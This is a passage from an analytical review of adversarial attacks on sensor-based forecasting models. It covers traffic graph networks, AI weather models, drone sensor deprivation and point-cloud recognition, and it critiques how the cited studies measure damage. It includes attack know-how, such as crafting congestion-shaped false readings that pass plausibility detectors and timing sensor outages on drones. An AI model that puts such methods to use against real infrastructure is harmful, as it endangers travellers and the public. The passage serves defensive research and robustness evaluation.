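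*DEEXP* (Moghadas Gholian, Fiandrino and colleagues, 2025), a study of mobile-phone traffic, comes closest to a matched comparison with full control. It forecasts the load on the central cell of a 5-by-5 grid. The attacker either adds traffic to one cell or uses a gradient attack to spread the same total over the grid. Both attacks therefore have the same L1 limit, under which the best single input should, to first order, do as much damage as any spread. The paper claims in its introduction that attacking the single most relevant base station does more damage than the gradient attack. But in its results, the gradient attack and an exhaustive search for the worst single cell caused the highest errors. Attacks on cells chosen by explanation tools came close to the exhaustive search only when the added traffic was small.

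### Error at the attacked sensors and elsewhere

The 2022 study reports a global error and a "local" one, which, despite its name, is the average change in the forecast over all sensors, attacked or not. The study gives separate figures for attacked sensors and their neighbours only in an introductory example, in which the attacker altered a random 10% of the Bay Area sensors. Accuracy fell by 60.4% at the attacked sensors during the morning peak and by up to 47.2% at their neighbours. If the researchers calculated these percentages as they did the 67.8%, the error grew about 2.5-fold at the attacked sensors and up to 1.9-fold at their neighbours. They give no figure for sensors further away.

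The rise in average error can sometimes show that damage must have spread beyond the attacked sensors. The attack on MTGNN raised the average error by 12.8 mph. If all of that increase had come from the attacked 10% of sensors, their average error would have risen by 128 mph, which is implausible on any road. The same calculation for Graph WaveNet gives about 42 mph, so nearly all of its extra error could in principle have come from the attacked sensors.

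The effect of a false reading seems to stay local in short-range forecasts but spread to other roads in longer ones. For Graph WaveNet forecasts 15 minutes ahead, the saliency attack and the random attack gave almost the same error, 3.60 and 3.61 mph. At 45 minutes, the errors were 5.29 and 3.68 mph. A short-range forecast probably depends mostly on the sensor's own latest reading, so it matters little which sensors an attacker controls. In a longer forecast, traffic from neighbouring roads has time to arrive, so a false reading from a well-chosen sensor can do more harm.

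### The 2026 reassessment

In July 2026, Zhang argued in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting* that earlier studies had tested unrealistic attackers. Corrupting a sensor takes physical or network access to it, so an attacker is unlikely to alter the readings of 20% of a city's sensors. A realistic attacker also has no access to the model and sees only part of the network. The objection about the share of sensors applies to the upper part of the 2022 study's range and perhaps to its default of 10%, but hardly to an attack on one sensor in 200.

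Zhang's second objection is that an attacker probably has no interest in the city's average error. Someone who tampers with traffic data is more likely to want to slow the predicted journey on a rival's route, clear a road, or divert drivers past a particular place. Zhu and colleagues recount a real case in which an artist pulled 99 phones along an empty street in a handcart and made Google Maps show a jam there. Zhang therefore measures error only on a target corridor of five connected sensors, which make up 1.5% of the Bay Area network and 2.4% of the Los Angeles one.

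The last objection is to the limit on the size of each change. A small ε makes sense for a photograph that must look unaltered, but an attacker who controls a road sensor can report any speed the hardware allows. Zhang proposes two limits instead. The reading must stay within the sensor's range and be coherent, meaning it fits neighbouring and recent readings well enough to pass for real congestion.

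The attack pushes the forecast for the corridor towards a jam, with penalties to encourage coherent readings. The first penalises any difference between a reading and the average of its neighbours, and the second penalises sudden changes of trend. Under the second, consecutive readings of 65, 60 and 55 mph incur no penalty because the fall is steady, while readings of 65, 65 and 55 incur a penalty of 10. A third, small penalty on the total change discourages unnecessary alterations. The published objective has no explicit term for the sensor's range.

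A coherent attack has to alter more sensors, which is hard to reconcile with the first objection. A slowdown at one sensor looks odd if traffic flows freely all around it, so Zhang's default attacker also alters every sensor one link away from the corridor. Zhang doesn't report how many that is. On a graph as dense as the Los Angeles one that Zhu and colleagues used, a single sensor and its neighbours alone make up about 7% of the network.

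The table gives the error for the Bay Area corridor in miles per hour. The capped attack uses the older method of limiting each change to 0.5. The last three columns show the congestion-shaped attack against defended models.

| Forecaster | No attack | Capped attack | Congestion-shaped attack | Trained on capped attacks | Trained on congestion-shaped attacks | Same, with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
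| Graph WaveNet | 1.9 | 6.1 | 41.1 | 39.7 | 14.3 | 11.9 |
| STGCN | 2.1 | 8.2 | 47.3 | 45.5 | 13.7 | 12.6 |
| DCRNN | 2.0 | 29.0 | 56.5 | 48.7 | 17.2 | 15.0 |
| STTN | 2.1 | 5.5 | 40.2 | 20.4 | 7.1 | 5.6 |
| STAGGCN | 2.1 | 6.7 | 76.4 | 72.0 | 34.2 | 27.1 |

The new attack is far more damaging, but it also uses more sensors and has no cap, so the comparison doesn't show that coherence makes an attack stronger. Some of the errors are too large to be useful to an attacker. An average error of 76 mph, or the 105 mph that the same model reached in Los Angeles, implies forecasts of impossible speeds, which a simple check on the output would reject.

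A case study on Graph WaveNet is more convincing. The attacker lowered the readings on a Bay Area corridor from 68.7 to 58.6 mph, which looks like the start of ordinary congestion. The forecast fell to 31 mph, while the true speed was 68.1 mph. Most of this error comes from the model, since a forecaster that repeated the false readings would have been wrong by only about 10 mph. Training the model on the same kind of attack raised the forecast to 53.9 mph. Zhang calculates that the remaining error adds 26% to the predicted travel time on a five-mile corridor and says this is enough to trigger rerouting. The increase is about 70 seconds, and Zhang didn't test whether a routing service would react to it.

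Zhang's defence, VetTraffic, adds a detector that compares each sensor's reading with those of its neighbours and with its own recent readings, then gives the forecaster a suspicion score as an extra input. In the case study it brought the forecast to 60.3 mph. It improved on training alone in 13 of 15 combinations of model and dataset, but most of the gain in the Bay Area came from the training. In Los Angeles neither helped Graph WaveNet much. Its error was 30.5 mph undefended, 29.3 with training and 26.6 with the detector.

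### Which earlier conclusions survive

The 2021 result remains the best evidence that one false reading can spread through the graph and spoil many other forecasts. Zhang defines an attack that reaches a target only through its neighbours, but the published results don't test this spread because they cover corridors whose own sensors the attacker controls. The 2021 attack may be easier to spot than a slowdown along a whole road, though, because its lone false sensor disagrees with its neighbours by 15 km/h.

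The network-wide average error is not enough on its own to measure harm. The capped attack on Graph WaveNet more than tripled the corridor's error but added only about 0.06 mph to the average over 325 sensors. Zhang says the congestion-shaped attack also barely changes the network-wide error, but that is harder to accept. A rise of 39 mph at five sensors adds 0.6 mph to the average, about 30% of the normal error, even if every other forecast stays the same. An operator who tracked the average closely could well notice the increase but couldn't tell from it which sensors were affected.

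The value of careful selection was already doubtful for some models, and Zhang's results add to the doubt. Ranking sensors by their number of links gave the largest error in three of four tests, ahead of saliency and random choice. However, Zhang measured the error on the attacked sensors themselves, so each rule was judged on a different set of sensors. The test shows which sensors' own forecasts are easiest to spoil. It doesn't contradict the 2021 finding that the most connected sensor is a poor choice for damaging the rest of the network.

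An attacker can do damage without access to the target model. Attacks that Zhang built on one forecaster raised the error of every other forecaster tested, though by less than attacks built on the target itself. The transferred attacks became stronger as the attacker could observe more of the network. Earlier, in 2022, Liu and colleagues found that an attack built on a substitute model raised Graph WaveNet's error from 1.98 to 4.56 mph.

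The most reassuring earlier result, that adversarial training protects forecasts, has held up worst. In the 2022 study, this training cut the error under a random-sensor attack from 6.15 to about 2.5 mph, close to the normal 2.0. Zhang's results suggest that the protection holds mainly for the kind of attack used in training. Against congestion-shaped readings, a model trained on capped attacks did worse than an undefended one in 5 of 15 cases. But in some cases the same training helped a lot, roughly halving STTN's error in the Bay Area and cutting it by nearly two-thirds on a third dataset, so Zhang goes too far in calling the defense nearly useless.

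## Weather forecasts: small changes to merged observations

Traffic forecasting models take each road sensor's reading as a separate input, but most AI weather models start from a map of the atmosphere that a forecasting centre has assembled from satellite, ground station, aircraft and balloon data. Researchers who attack the weather models alter this map directly. It's still an open question whether an attacker could produce the same alterations by falsifying readings from a few instruments.

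### How assimilation dilutes control

Data assimilation turns scattered observations into a value for every weather variable at every point of a regular grid. It starts from the background, a short forecast based on the previous map, and corrects it towards the new observations. In its simplest form,

new map = background + K × (observations − observations that the background predicts).

K contains a weight for each pair of an observation and a grid value. The weight is large when the observation is precise, the background is uncertain, and few other observations cover the same place.

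Suppose ten stations report the temperature at one grid point, and each station and the background have independent errors of the same typical size. Each of the eleven sources then gets a weight of 1/11, so an attacker who raises one station's reading by 1°C raises the map by about 0.09°C. The false reading is diluted less where observations are scarce. With only one station, its weight is 1/2 and the map rises by 0.5°C. The false map then feeds into the next background. If the forecast carries the error forward unchanged and the attacker repeats the same false reading, the error in the one-station case grows to 0.75°C, then 0.875°C, and approaches the full 1°C.

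A satellite observes many places, so an attacker who controls one can shift a large number of grid values, most of them slightly. The forecast's sensitivity to observation i is

hᵢ = sum of gⱼ × Kⱼᵢ over all grid values j,

where gⱼ is the forecast's sensitivity to grid value j and Kⱼᵢ is the weight of observation i in that value. The first-order damage formulas still apply, with hᵢ in place of gᵢ.

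Assimilation also restricts the shape of the changes an attacker can make. Each observation shifts the map in a fixed pattern, usually a smooth bump around its location, and the attacker can only combine the patterns of the observations they control. An attacker who alters the map directly does not have this restriction.

### The attack on GenCast

In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) attacked GenCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind. GenCast is a diffusion model. Given the two most recent states of the atmosphere, it gradually refines random noise into a plausible next state, which it then uses as an input to predict the state after that.

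The attacker knows the model completely. They choose a score that is low when the forecast shows the event they want, such as a hurricane or a heat wave, and search for changes to the two input states that make the score as low as possible. For each weather variable, the changes must average zero and have a standard deviation of at most ε. These limits are meant to make the changes look like ordinary measurement noise.

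The poster by Imgrund and colleagues shows Hurricane Katrina with a false destination and an altered forecast of a European heat wave in 2006. It also plots the deviation the attack causes as the noise increases by up to 0.25%. The plots' scales extend to 30 metres per second for wind speed and 25 degrees for temperature, so the largest deviations are presumably about that large, which would be enough to make a forecast show a severe storm that isn't real.

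Some of this response could be realistic, because the real atmosphere is also sensitive to its starting state. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026), which also uses GenCast, distinguishes physically plausible changes to the atmosphere from adversarial ones that exploit flaws in the model. Running a physics-based model from the altered map would help to distinguish the two here, as it would in the heat exchanger case.

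### What the 0.1% measures

According to the abstract, the attack changes less than 0.1% of the measurements, which is "comparable to tampering with data from a single meteorological satellite". The 0.1% figure matches the noise level on the poster's axis rather than a count of altered values, so this isn't a sparse attack with a control fraction below 0.1%.

The constraint limits the overall size of the changes to each variable, but not how many values the attacker may change. If the changes to a variable's n grid values average zero and have a standard deviation of at most ε, their squares sum to at most n × ε². The values therefore share an L2 limit of ε√n. Under such a limit, the best first-order attack changes every value in proportion to its sensitivity. Requiring the changes to average zero also tends to spread them, because subtracting the average shifts every value slightly.

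The GenCast attack is therefore a full-control attack with a very small budget, not a top-n% attack. Its changes may still be largest near the target, but the constraint doesn't require this.

A 0.1% increase in noise may also understate the size of the attacker's changes. Independent errors combine by their squares, so if the percentage refers to the total noise after the attack, the changes could be 4.5% as large as the existing noise.

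No experiment supports the comparison with a satellite. Imgrund and colleagues say modern forecasting uses nearly one hundred satellites, so one satellite is about 1% of them, though satellites supply very different amounts of data. According to the poster, the work shows that "a single satellite can reliably control any aspect of the weather forecast". But the formula on the same poster adds the changes directly to GenCast's two input states, not to the data from a satellite.

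### Restricting the attack to 75% of locations

Deng, Galib and colleagues (2025) call their attack in *FABLE* "localized", referring to the forecast they want to change, not the inputs they alter. In their main temperature test, the attacker tries to shift the forecast for one American city by 9 to 10 kelvin without changing forecasts elsewhere.

The experiments include two unrestricted attacks, one using PGD and the other using Adam, a gradient method that adapts the size of its steps. They also include the saliency attack from the 2022 traffic study, which can alter the highest-ranked 75% of locations (990 of 1,320 in North America, or 1,536 of 2,048 worldwide). The table gives the total error, in standardised units, relative to the attacker's chosen forecast at the targeted places and times. A lower number means a more successful attack. The North American forecasts come from a graph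 neural network called CLCRN and the global ones from a version of NVIDIA's FourCastNet.

| Forecast | PGD, all locations | PGD, top 75% | Adam, all locations | FABLE | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, North America | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 2.22 |
| Precipitation, North America | 63.0 | 64.2 | 63.0 | 69.4 | 69.0 |
| Temperature, global | 0.69 | 6.09 | 0.63 | 3.05 | 37.6 |
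| Solar radiation, global | 1.62 | 7.78 | 1.52 | 3.87 | 61.7 |

Restricting the attack to the top 75% of locations raised the error by only 2–3% in North America, but by a factor of five to nine in the global forecasts. Those factors are large partly because the unrestricted attack came so close to its target. Compared with random noise, PGD reduced the error in global temperature by 98% with all locations and by 84% with the top 75%. This is only a rough substitute for a damage ratio, because there is no figure for unaltered inputs.

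Even a fall from 98% to 84% is surprising, since the lowest-ranked quarter of locations should matter little. The ranking is a more likely cause than the limit on how much the attacker could change each value. The ranking ignores negative gradients, so it can exclude a location where raising the reading would help the attacker. The limit is unlikely to be the cause because it was 2.5 standard deviations, or about 53 kelvin for global temperature, and the average change was less than 1% of that.

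This is the only weather study reviewed here that limits the attack to the highest-ranked locations, but its control fraction of 75% is far too high to show what an attacker with a few stations could do.

### The cost of avoiding large-scale changes

FABLE itself can alter every location, but it restricts the kind of change. It uses a wavelet transform to separate the input into components that vary smoothly over space and time and components that vary sharply from one value to the next. In one dimension, neighbouring values a and b become (a + b)/√2, the smooth part, and (a − b)/√2, the detail. Among the detail components, the attack penalises changes to the smoother ones most, so most of the alteration goes into fine detail, where it disturbs the broad weather pattern less.

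FABLE uses Adam, so the unrestricted Adam attack is the fairest comparison. The restriction raised the error at the target by 3% for North American temperature and 10% for precipitation, and multiplied it by 4.8 for global temperature and 2.5 for solar radiation. But it also reduced the average change to an input by 6% for North American temperature and by 52–64% for the other three.

On precipitation, FABLE came no closer to the target than random noise did, although it disturbed other forecasts far less. Even the best attack improved on noise by only about 9%, so none of the methods controlled rainfall well. On global temperature, FABLE caused a larger error outside the target area (21.6) than the unrestricted Adam attack did (14.5), contrary to Deng and colleagues' claim that its errors there are consistently smaller than those of the other attacks.

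A separate test on North American temperature measures the cost of the penalty more directly:

| Strength of penalty | Error at the target | Average change to an input |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.379 | 0.0301 |
| 10⁻⁶ (the default) | 0.393 | 0.0135 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.459 | 0.0025 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.575 | 0.0006 |
| 10⁻³ | 2.050 | 0.0004 |

An attacker could reduce the average change twelvefold with only a 21% increase in target error, or fiftyfold with a 52% increase. Most of the change in the unpenalised attack was therefore unnecessary, and small averages like the one in the GenCast attack are less remarkable than they seem. With the strongest penalty, however, the attack did little better than noise.

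Deng and colleagues also tested three detectors, and each had its worst or joint-worst overall score against FABLE. Isolation Forest caught 95% of FABLE's altered inputs, but only 65% of the inputs it flagged had been altered. If the test contained equal numbers of altered and unaltered inputs, it also flagged about half of the unaltered ones, which would make it useless in practice. A simpler detector raised few false alarms but caught only 7% of the attacks.

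### One variable and one region

Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Fails*, come closer to a sparse attack. Their version of FourCastNet takes 20 variables on a grid of 721 by 1,440 points, or about 20.8 million numbers. In one experiment, they altered only the temperature two metres above the ground, which is 5% of the inputs. In another, they altered that temperature only within a patch of 200 by 300 points over South America. The patch covers 5.8% of the grid, so the altered temperatures make up 0.29% of the inputs.

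The attacker wants the 24-hour forecast to resemble the weather expected after 120 hours. An unrestricted attack achieved this fairly well on the published maps, and altering temperature alone gave similar results. The patch attack changed the forecast over South America, but the resulting temperatures didn't match the target. Arif and colleagues suggest that the model mixes information from different places and so weakens a local change. They don't give the error of either restricted attack, so readers can judge the effect of the restrictions only from the maps. They also penalise abrupt changes, which removes an obvious patch from the altered map, but give no figure for how much this weakens the attack.

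They report the size of each attack as its L2 norm divided by that of random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, added to all 20 variables. The ratio is 0.565 for the temperature attack and 0.105 for the patch attack, and they conclude that both attacks are smaller than noise that FourCastNet tolerates.

This comparison is misleading because the noise is spread over all 20.8 million inputs and the attacks are not. The typical change to an altered value is

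0.3 × 0.565 × √20 ≈ 0.76 standard deviations for the temperature attack, and

0.3 × 0.105 × √(20.8 million / 60,000) ≈ 0.59 for the patch attack.

Each altered value therefore moved about two to two and a half times as far as the noise would have moved it. Deng and colleagues give a standard deviation of 21 kelvin for global temperature, which makes the typical changes about 16 and 12 kelvin. A forecaster would probably notice if a large part of South America were suddenly 12 kelvin too warm or too cold.

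These results suggest that restricting an attack to one variable weakens it only a little if the attacker can make large changes, while restricting it to one region weakens it more. They don't establish either point firmly, since the experiments seem to use a single starting state from 2018 and no random or matched baseline.

### From false observations to a false map

None of these attacks passes through assimilation. The attacks in *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (Deng, Santos and colleagues, 2025) redirect predicted cyclones, but they too alter either a weather model's gridded input or its finished forecast. No published study, including work from 2026, appears to have falsified raw observations, run them through quality control and assimilation, and measured the effect on an AI forecast.

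Much of the damage would probably disappear. Forecasting centres compare each observation with the background and reject those that differ too much. They also estimate and remove steady biases in satellite data, which could cancel a constant false offset. Assimilation also tends to smooth corrections over neighbouring grid values, which would probably remove much of the fine detail that FABLE relies on. False observations may be unable to produce the sharp pattern that most distorts the forecast.

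But the attacker doesn't have to reproduce that pattern. With a model of the assimilation system, they could calculate the sensitivities hᵢ and look for the most harmful changes to the observations they control. A small, smooth error in a sensitive region might be enough, and quality control is designed mainly to catch faulty instruments, not readings chosen to look plausible. A fair test of the GenCast study's comparison would measure the damage ratio this attacker could achieve by controlling one satellite.

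Some attackers may not need to influence a forecast. Deng, Santos and colleagues mention that French authorities investigated suspected tampering with temperature sensors at Charles de Gaulle airport after unusual spikes in the readings coincided with profitable bets on the weather. If the bets depended on the recorded temperature, a false reading at one station would have been enough to win them.

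Newer models may remove the separate assimilation step. *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) cites several, including GraphDOP, that forecast directly from observations. An attacker who falsified one satellite's data would then control a definite share of the model's inputs, so researchers could measure a top-n% attack on a weather forecast the same way as one on road sensors.

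## Withheld readings: random loss and chosen loss

Models that forecast directly from observations sometimes have to run with some of them missing. Stations lose power, gauges clog, and an attacker may be able to block a sensor's readings without being able to falsify them. The damage depends on what the model uses in place of the missing reading and on whether other sensors provide the same information.

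### What the model receives instead

Most models need a fixed number of inputs, so a missing reading has to be replaced with some value. The simplest substitute is zero, but its meaning depends on how the developers scaled the inputs. If they rescaled each input to have an average of zero, zero stands for an average reading. If they rescaled it to run from −1 to 1, zero is the middle of the range, which for rainfall could be a downpour.

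Another option is to repeat the last value received. This is accurate at first but gets worse as conditions change. If a temperature rises by 0.1°C a minute, a value received ten minutes ago is 1°C too low.

A model can also receive a mask, an extra input that marks which readings are real, so that it can rely on those. The operator of a Kalman filter can get the same effect by assigning the missing sensor a very large error variance.

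The designer doesn't always control which of these happens. Erba, Castellanos and colleagues (2024) found in *Sensor Deprivation Attacks for Stealthy UAV Manipulation* that when a drone's sensor stops updating, the flight controller may receive no data, a constant default value, erroneous values or repeats of the last reading.

### The first-order effect of a missing reading

Suppose sensor i would have reported xᵢ and the model receives the substitute cᵢ. To first order, losing the sensors in a set S shifts the output by

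sum of gᵢ × (cᵢ − xᵢ) over S.

This is the formula for altered readings, with cᵢ − xᵢ as the change. Unlike an attacker who alters readings, one who withholds them can't pick the change, because its sign and size depend on the substitute and on the true conditions at that moment. This attacker can only choose which sensors to silence and when.

The most sensitive sensor may therefore be a poor one to silence. In the 100-sensor example, suppose the model replaces a missing reading with that sensor's average. The strongest sensor, with sensitivity 10, reads 0.1 above its average, so losing it shifts the output by −1. A middling sensor, with sensitivity 2, reads 3 below its average, so losing it shifts the output by +6. Losing both shifts the output by only +5, so an attacker who could silence both would do better to silence only the middling one.

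The shifts caused by these accidents average out over many occasions. If all 100 readings vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the shifts from missing readings partly cancel, and the root mean square of their total is √(sum of gᵢ²) over the lost sensors. The table compares this with an attack that moves each reading by one standard deviation in the harmful direction.

| Sensors affected | Shift if altered | Typical shift if lost |
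|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 10 | 10 |
| Top 10% | 28 | 11.7 |
| Random 10% | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| All | 46 | 11.8 |

The loss column has the same values as a shared L2 limit of 1, although there is no budget to divide here. Losing the top 10% of readings does almost as much damage as losing all of them, because a linear model with no readings gives its average output, and its error can't exceed the distance between the true output and that average.

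If the substitute is a value that the sensor could have reported, and the model isn't told that the reading is missing, withholding can't do more harm than the most harmful alteration of the same sensors under the range rule, because the attacker could have reported the substitute. Alteration can do far more harm than withholding, as it did for the wearable devices when the person was lying down.

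The independence assumption matters a great deal because if all the readings rise and fall together and push the output the same way, the missing contributions add up instead of partly cancelling. Losing every reading then typically shifts the output by 46. But when readings move together, the model can also estimate a missing one from the rest, if its designers have built it to do so.

### Why testing one sensor at a time misleads

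Dropping each sensor in turn and ranking them by the damage fails to identify the critical ones when sensors back each other up. Suppose a plant has a main gauge A, a backup gauge B that measures the same quantity, and two unrelated gauges C and D. The model uses B only if A is missing. Losing both A and B causes an error of 12. Losing C adds 4 to any existing error, and losing D adds 3. The table shows the results for a rough backup and an exact one.

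| Gauges lost | Error with a rough backup | Error with an exact backup |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 4 |
| D | 3 | 3 |
| Top two from the one-at-a-time ranking | 9 (A and C) | 7 (C and D) |
| Two chosen greedily | 12 (A and B) | 7 (C and D) |
| Worst pair | 12 (A and B) | 12 (A and B) |

With the rough backup, a one-shot ranking puts B last, although B is the most important gauge once A is gone. Greedy selection removes A and measures the remaining gauges again, which shows that losing B now adds 7. With the exact backup, greedy selection fails too, because neither A nor B looks worth removing on its own, so it removes neither and misses the effect of losing both.

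Testing every pair would catch this, but for 100 sensors that takes 4,950 tests, and testing every group of three takes 161,700. A greedy search for ten sensors needs only 955 tests and a one-shot ranking needs 100, so attackers and testers accept the errors these methods make.

### Every combination of four flow sensors

Researchers can test every combination of missing sensors when a model has very few. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Flow Field Reconstruction via Voronoi-Enhanced Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, for a model that reconstructs the flow in a square cavity where a sliding lid stirs the fluid. The model spreads the readings from four sensors over a grid, giving the nearest sensor the most weight at each point. When a sensor fails, the model fills its area with readings from the others.

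The table gives the error in flow speed as a percentage of the true field's size. The averages, calculated from the published figures, show the error that random loss would cause.

| Sensors lost | Least harmful loss | Average | Most harmful loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| 1 | 5.5% | 9.3% | 14.8% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 14.0% | 21.8% |
| 3 | 14.8% | 17.8% | 25.1% |

Xiao and colleagues describe the decline as gradual, but their examples are the least harmful loss of one sensor and the least harmful loss of two. Losing sensor S2 alone multiplied the error by 3.5 and was as bad as losing S1, S2 and S3 together.

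One-shot ranking works here. It removes S2 first, then S4, then S1, as do greedy selection and the full search. Redundancy doesn't always make one-at-a-time scores misleading.

Losing more sensors sometimes lowered the error. After S2 had failed, losing S3 as well reduced it from 14.8% to 14.4%. With only S1 and S3 working, the error was 21.8%, and it fell to 16.4% when S3 failed too and only S1 was left. This is likely because S3's reading is a poor guide to the areas it has to cover when its neighbours fail.

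These errors may be higher in practice. The test uses the same steady flow that Xiao and colleagues used to train the model, so the network may have stored part of the answer in its weights.

### Random loss of weather stations

Two regional weather models from Microsoft show that random loss can do little harm in a dense network. One of them, OMG-HD (Zhao, Bian and colleagues, 2024), forecasts up to 12 hours ahead for the contiguous United States, using satellite and radar data and more than 18,000 ground stations. Its accuracy declined only slightly when the researchers withheld a random 5%, 15%, 30% and 50% of the stations at forecast time. It still did better than HRRR, the US weather service's physics-based model for short-range forecasts, except on temperature and wind in the first two hours and the last four.

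ObsCast, a successor that forecasts up to 18 hours ahead, gave similar results. Zhao, Xiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* that withholding 30% of the stations made almost no visible difference and withholding 50% raised the error modestly. ObsCast still outperformed HRRR in both tests.

Both models put zero in the grid cells that have no reading. Here that works much like a mask, though in many models it would be a crude substitute. Only about 3% of the 655,360 cells in OMG-HD's grid contain a station, so the model learned from grids that are nearly all zeros. A missing station adds one more empty cell.

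A dense network also limits the harm from lost stations. In the earlier assimilation example, ten stations and a background forecast had equal weights. If five stations drop out and the system knows it, the remaining six sources each get 1/6 of the weight, and the typical error of the estimate rises by 35%. If the only sources are one station and the background, losing the station raises the error by 41%. Losing the only station in a remote area can do more harm there than losing half the stations does in a well-covered area. OMG-HD's stations are dense along the coasts and sparse in the mountainous West and the Great Plains.

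A random test hardly ever removes all the stations in an area. If an area has ten stations and each has a 50% chance of dropping out, all ten go missing together about once in 1,000 draws. A regional power cut or an attack on one network operator could easily remove them all. The tests also left the satellite and radar data untouched, and the results are averages over the whole region, which could hide a bad forecast for one city.

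The test doesn't support Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that ObsCast does not "depend excessively on any particular subset of surface stations". It shows that the model doesn't depend heavily on most random halves of the network, but nobody searched for a subset that mattered. The test better supports their conclusion that the model can handle intermittent outages and delayed reports, at least if the outages are scattered.

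### One gauge out of eight

Ding and Zhang (2025), in *Optimizing Sensor Placement in Urban Storm Sewers*, found the opposite in a small network. They simulated the storm sewers of a neighbourhood in Duluth, Minnesota, and used a few sensors to reconstruct the peak flow at all 77 nodes. Their score for the fit is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average flow.

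With all eight sensors, the middle half of the scores lay between 0.98 and 0.99. That range fell to 0.05–0.26 without the sensor at node 96, and to 0.36–0.45 without the one at node OF-02. Losing the sensor at OF-03 or node 163 made almost no difference. Only two or three of the eight sensors were critical, so removing one at random would reveal no serious problem in at least five cases out of eight.

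The order in which the placement method picked the sensors did not predict which losses would do the most damage. OF-03 and node 163 ranked high, but losing them did the least damage, while the two most critical sensors ranked lower. The method picks each location for the information it adds to those already chosen, whereas a failure test compares it with all seven others.

Ding and Zhang therefore calculated how much of each sensor's contribution the remaining sensors can't reproduce. This measure explained about 69% of the variation in the average score after a loss. Node 163 still ranked as important by this measure, probably because a sensor can be the only source for a flow pattern that rarely occurs in real storms. Losing such a sensor does little harm.

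The other seven sensors can still provide useful information about the flow despite the collapse, since the method scored 0.92–0.95 when fitted for only three sensors. The method describes the flow as a mixture of patterns learned from simulations, and it seems to use as many patterns as there are sensors. Seven readings can't determine the amounts of eight patterns, so the method picks the smallest set of amounts that fits, which can be badly wrong. Fitting fewer patterns after a failure might recover much of the accuracy.

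Random measurement errors did far less harm than the loss of node 96. With three sensors, errors of up to 15% in the readings lowered the score only to 0.87–0.91. A network that tolerates noisy readings may still depend completely on one sensor.

### When the neighbours can compensate

Mousavi, Jones and Eldredge (2025), in *Sequential estimation of disturbed aerodynamic flows from sparse measurements*, had better results with 11 pressure sensors on a simulated wing. They used a type of Kalman filter to estimate the lift and the surrounding airflow as a gust passed. To simulate the failure of a sensor, they raised its assumed error variance a thousandfold, so the filter gave its readings almost no weight.

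They first removed sensor 7, near the leading edge, which was among the most informative during the gust. The error in lift rose modestly from 3%. The reconstructed airflow lost more accuracy but kept its main features, because the filter gave more weight to the neighbouring sensors. Removing sensor 2, near the trailing edge, had almost no effect.

Removing sensors 2, 7 and 11 gave a slightly better estimate of the airflow than removing sensor 7 alone. Mousavi and colleagues suggest that sensors 2 and 11 largely repeat what other sensors measure, and that dropping them made the filter's calculation more stable. But the difference was small and the filter adds random noise to its samples, so chance might also explain the improvement.

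The filter in these tests has information about which sensor has failed. If sensor 7 had frozen at an old value and the filter had kept using it, the neighbouring sensors would have had to make up for the lost reading and also outweigh the false one. The results also come from one gust at one wing angle, and a different gust would change which sensors are critical. In earlier work with another kind of gust, the most informative sensors were on the upper side of the wing. An attacker who must choose a sensor in advance can't be sure it will matter when the gust arrives.

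### Deliberate withholding

Erba and colleagues studied an attacker who deprives a drone of fresh sensor data. In their experiments, the drone crashed or strayed more than 30 metres from its planned path. This is far worse than anything in the weather tests, partly because a drone acts on its estimates many times a second. A stale reading leads to a wrong correction, which changes the drone's motion and makes the reading even less accurate. The loss of data could also stop the controller's state estimation completely, and no formula based on substitute values covers that kind of damage.

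The attacker can't choose the value that replaces a withheld reading but can choose when to withhold it. Erba and colleagues found that good timing increased the harm. This is consistent with the first-order formula, since the same substitute can be nearly right at one moment and badly wrong at another.

The clearest comparison between chosen and random loss comes from 3D object recognition. A laser scanner records an object as a point cloud, a list of points on its surface. In *PointCloud Saliency Maps* (2018), an attacker deleted 200 of the 1,024 points in each cloud (19.5%) before a model called PointNet tried to recognise the object.

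| Points deleted | Accuracy on 3D-MNIST (digits) | Accuracy on ModelNet40 (everyday objects) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 at random | 94.8% | 87.7% |
| The 200 most salient | 49.2% | 44.3% |

Accuracy stayed close to the original after random deletion. Choosing which points to delete multiplied the error rate by nearly ten on the digits and by 4.5 on the objects. Unlike the random attacks on the heat exchanger, the random-deletion baseline isolates the effect of choosing the inputs, because the attacker doesn't set new values for deleted points.

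Random deletion does so little damage because neighbouring points describe the same piece of surface. *Noise Injection-based Regularization for Point Cloud Processing* (2021) notes that dropping points uniformly makes the cloud sparser but preserves its important shapes, and that doing so during training can even improve a model. But an adversary who deletes all the points on a chair's legs removes the legs from the cloud, because no neighbouring points remain to describe them.

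Deleting a point is an all-or-nothing change, so an attacker can't directly compute a slope for its effect. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (2023), a survey, describes a variant that instead moves the salient points to the centre of the cloud, which alters the shape in much the same way. Because each point moves to a fixed position, the attacker can again estimate the damage as sensitivity times distance moved.

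Other attacks on point clouds choose points greedily. *Understanding Key Point Cloud Features for Development Three-dimensional Adversarial Attacks* (2022) describes one that removes the most important point for the true class and then recalculates the importance of the rest. The survey also describes a method that tries points in random order and drops each one whose removal makes a wrong answer more likely. Like the pixel attacks that check the loss, this method measures the effect of each deletion instead of relying on a ranking.

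The damage also depends on the model. In *PointCutMix* (2021), a 200-point attack on ModelNet40 left PointNet++ with 69% accuracy and DGCNN with 55%. Training on mixtures of different point clouds raised these accuracies to 86–88% and 81–86%.

One scanner supplies all 1,024 points, so these experiments are closer to a scan with part of the view blocked, and they don't show what happens when a device fails.

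### What a random-loss test can certify

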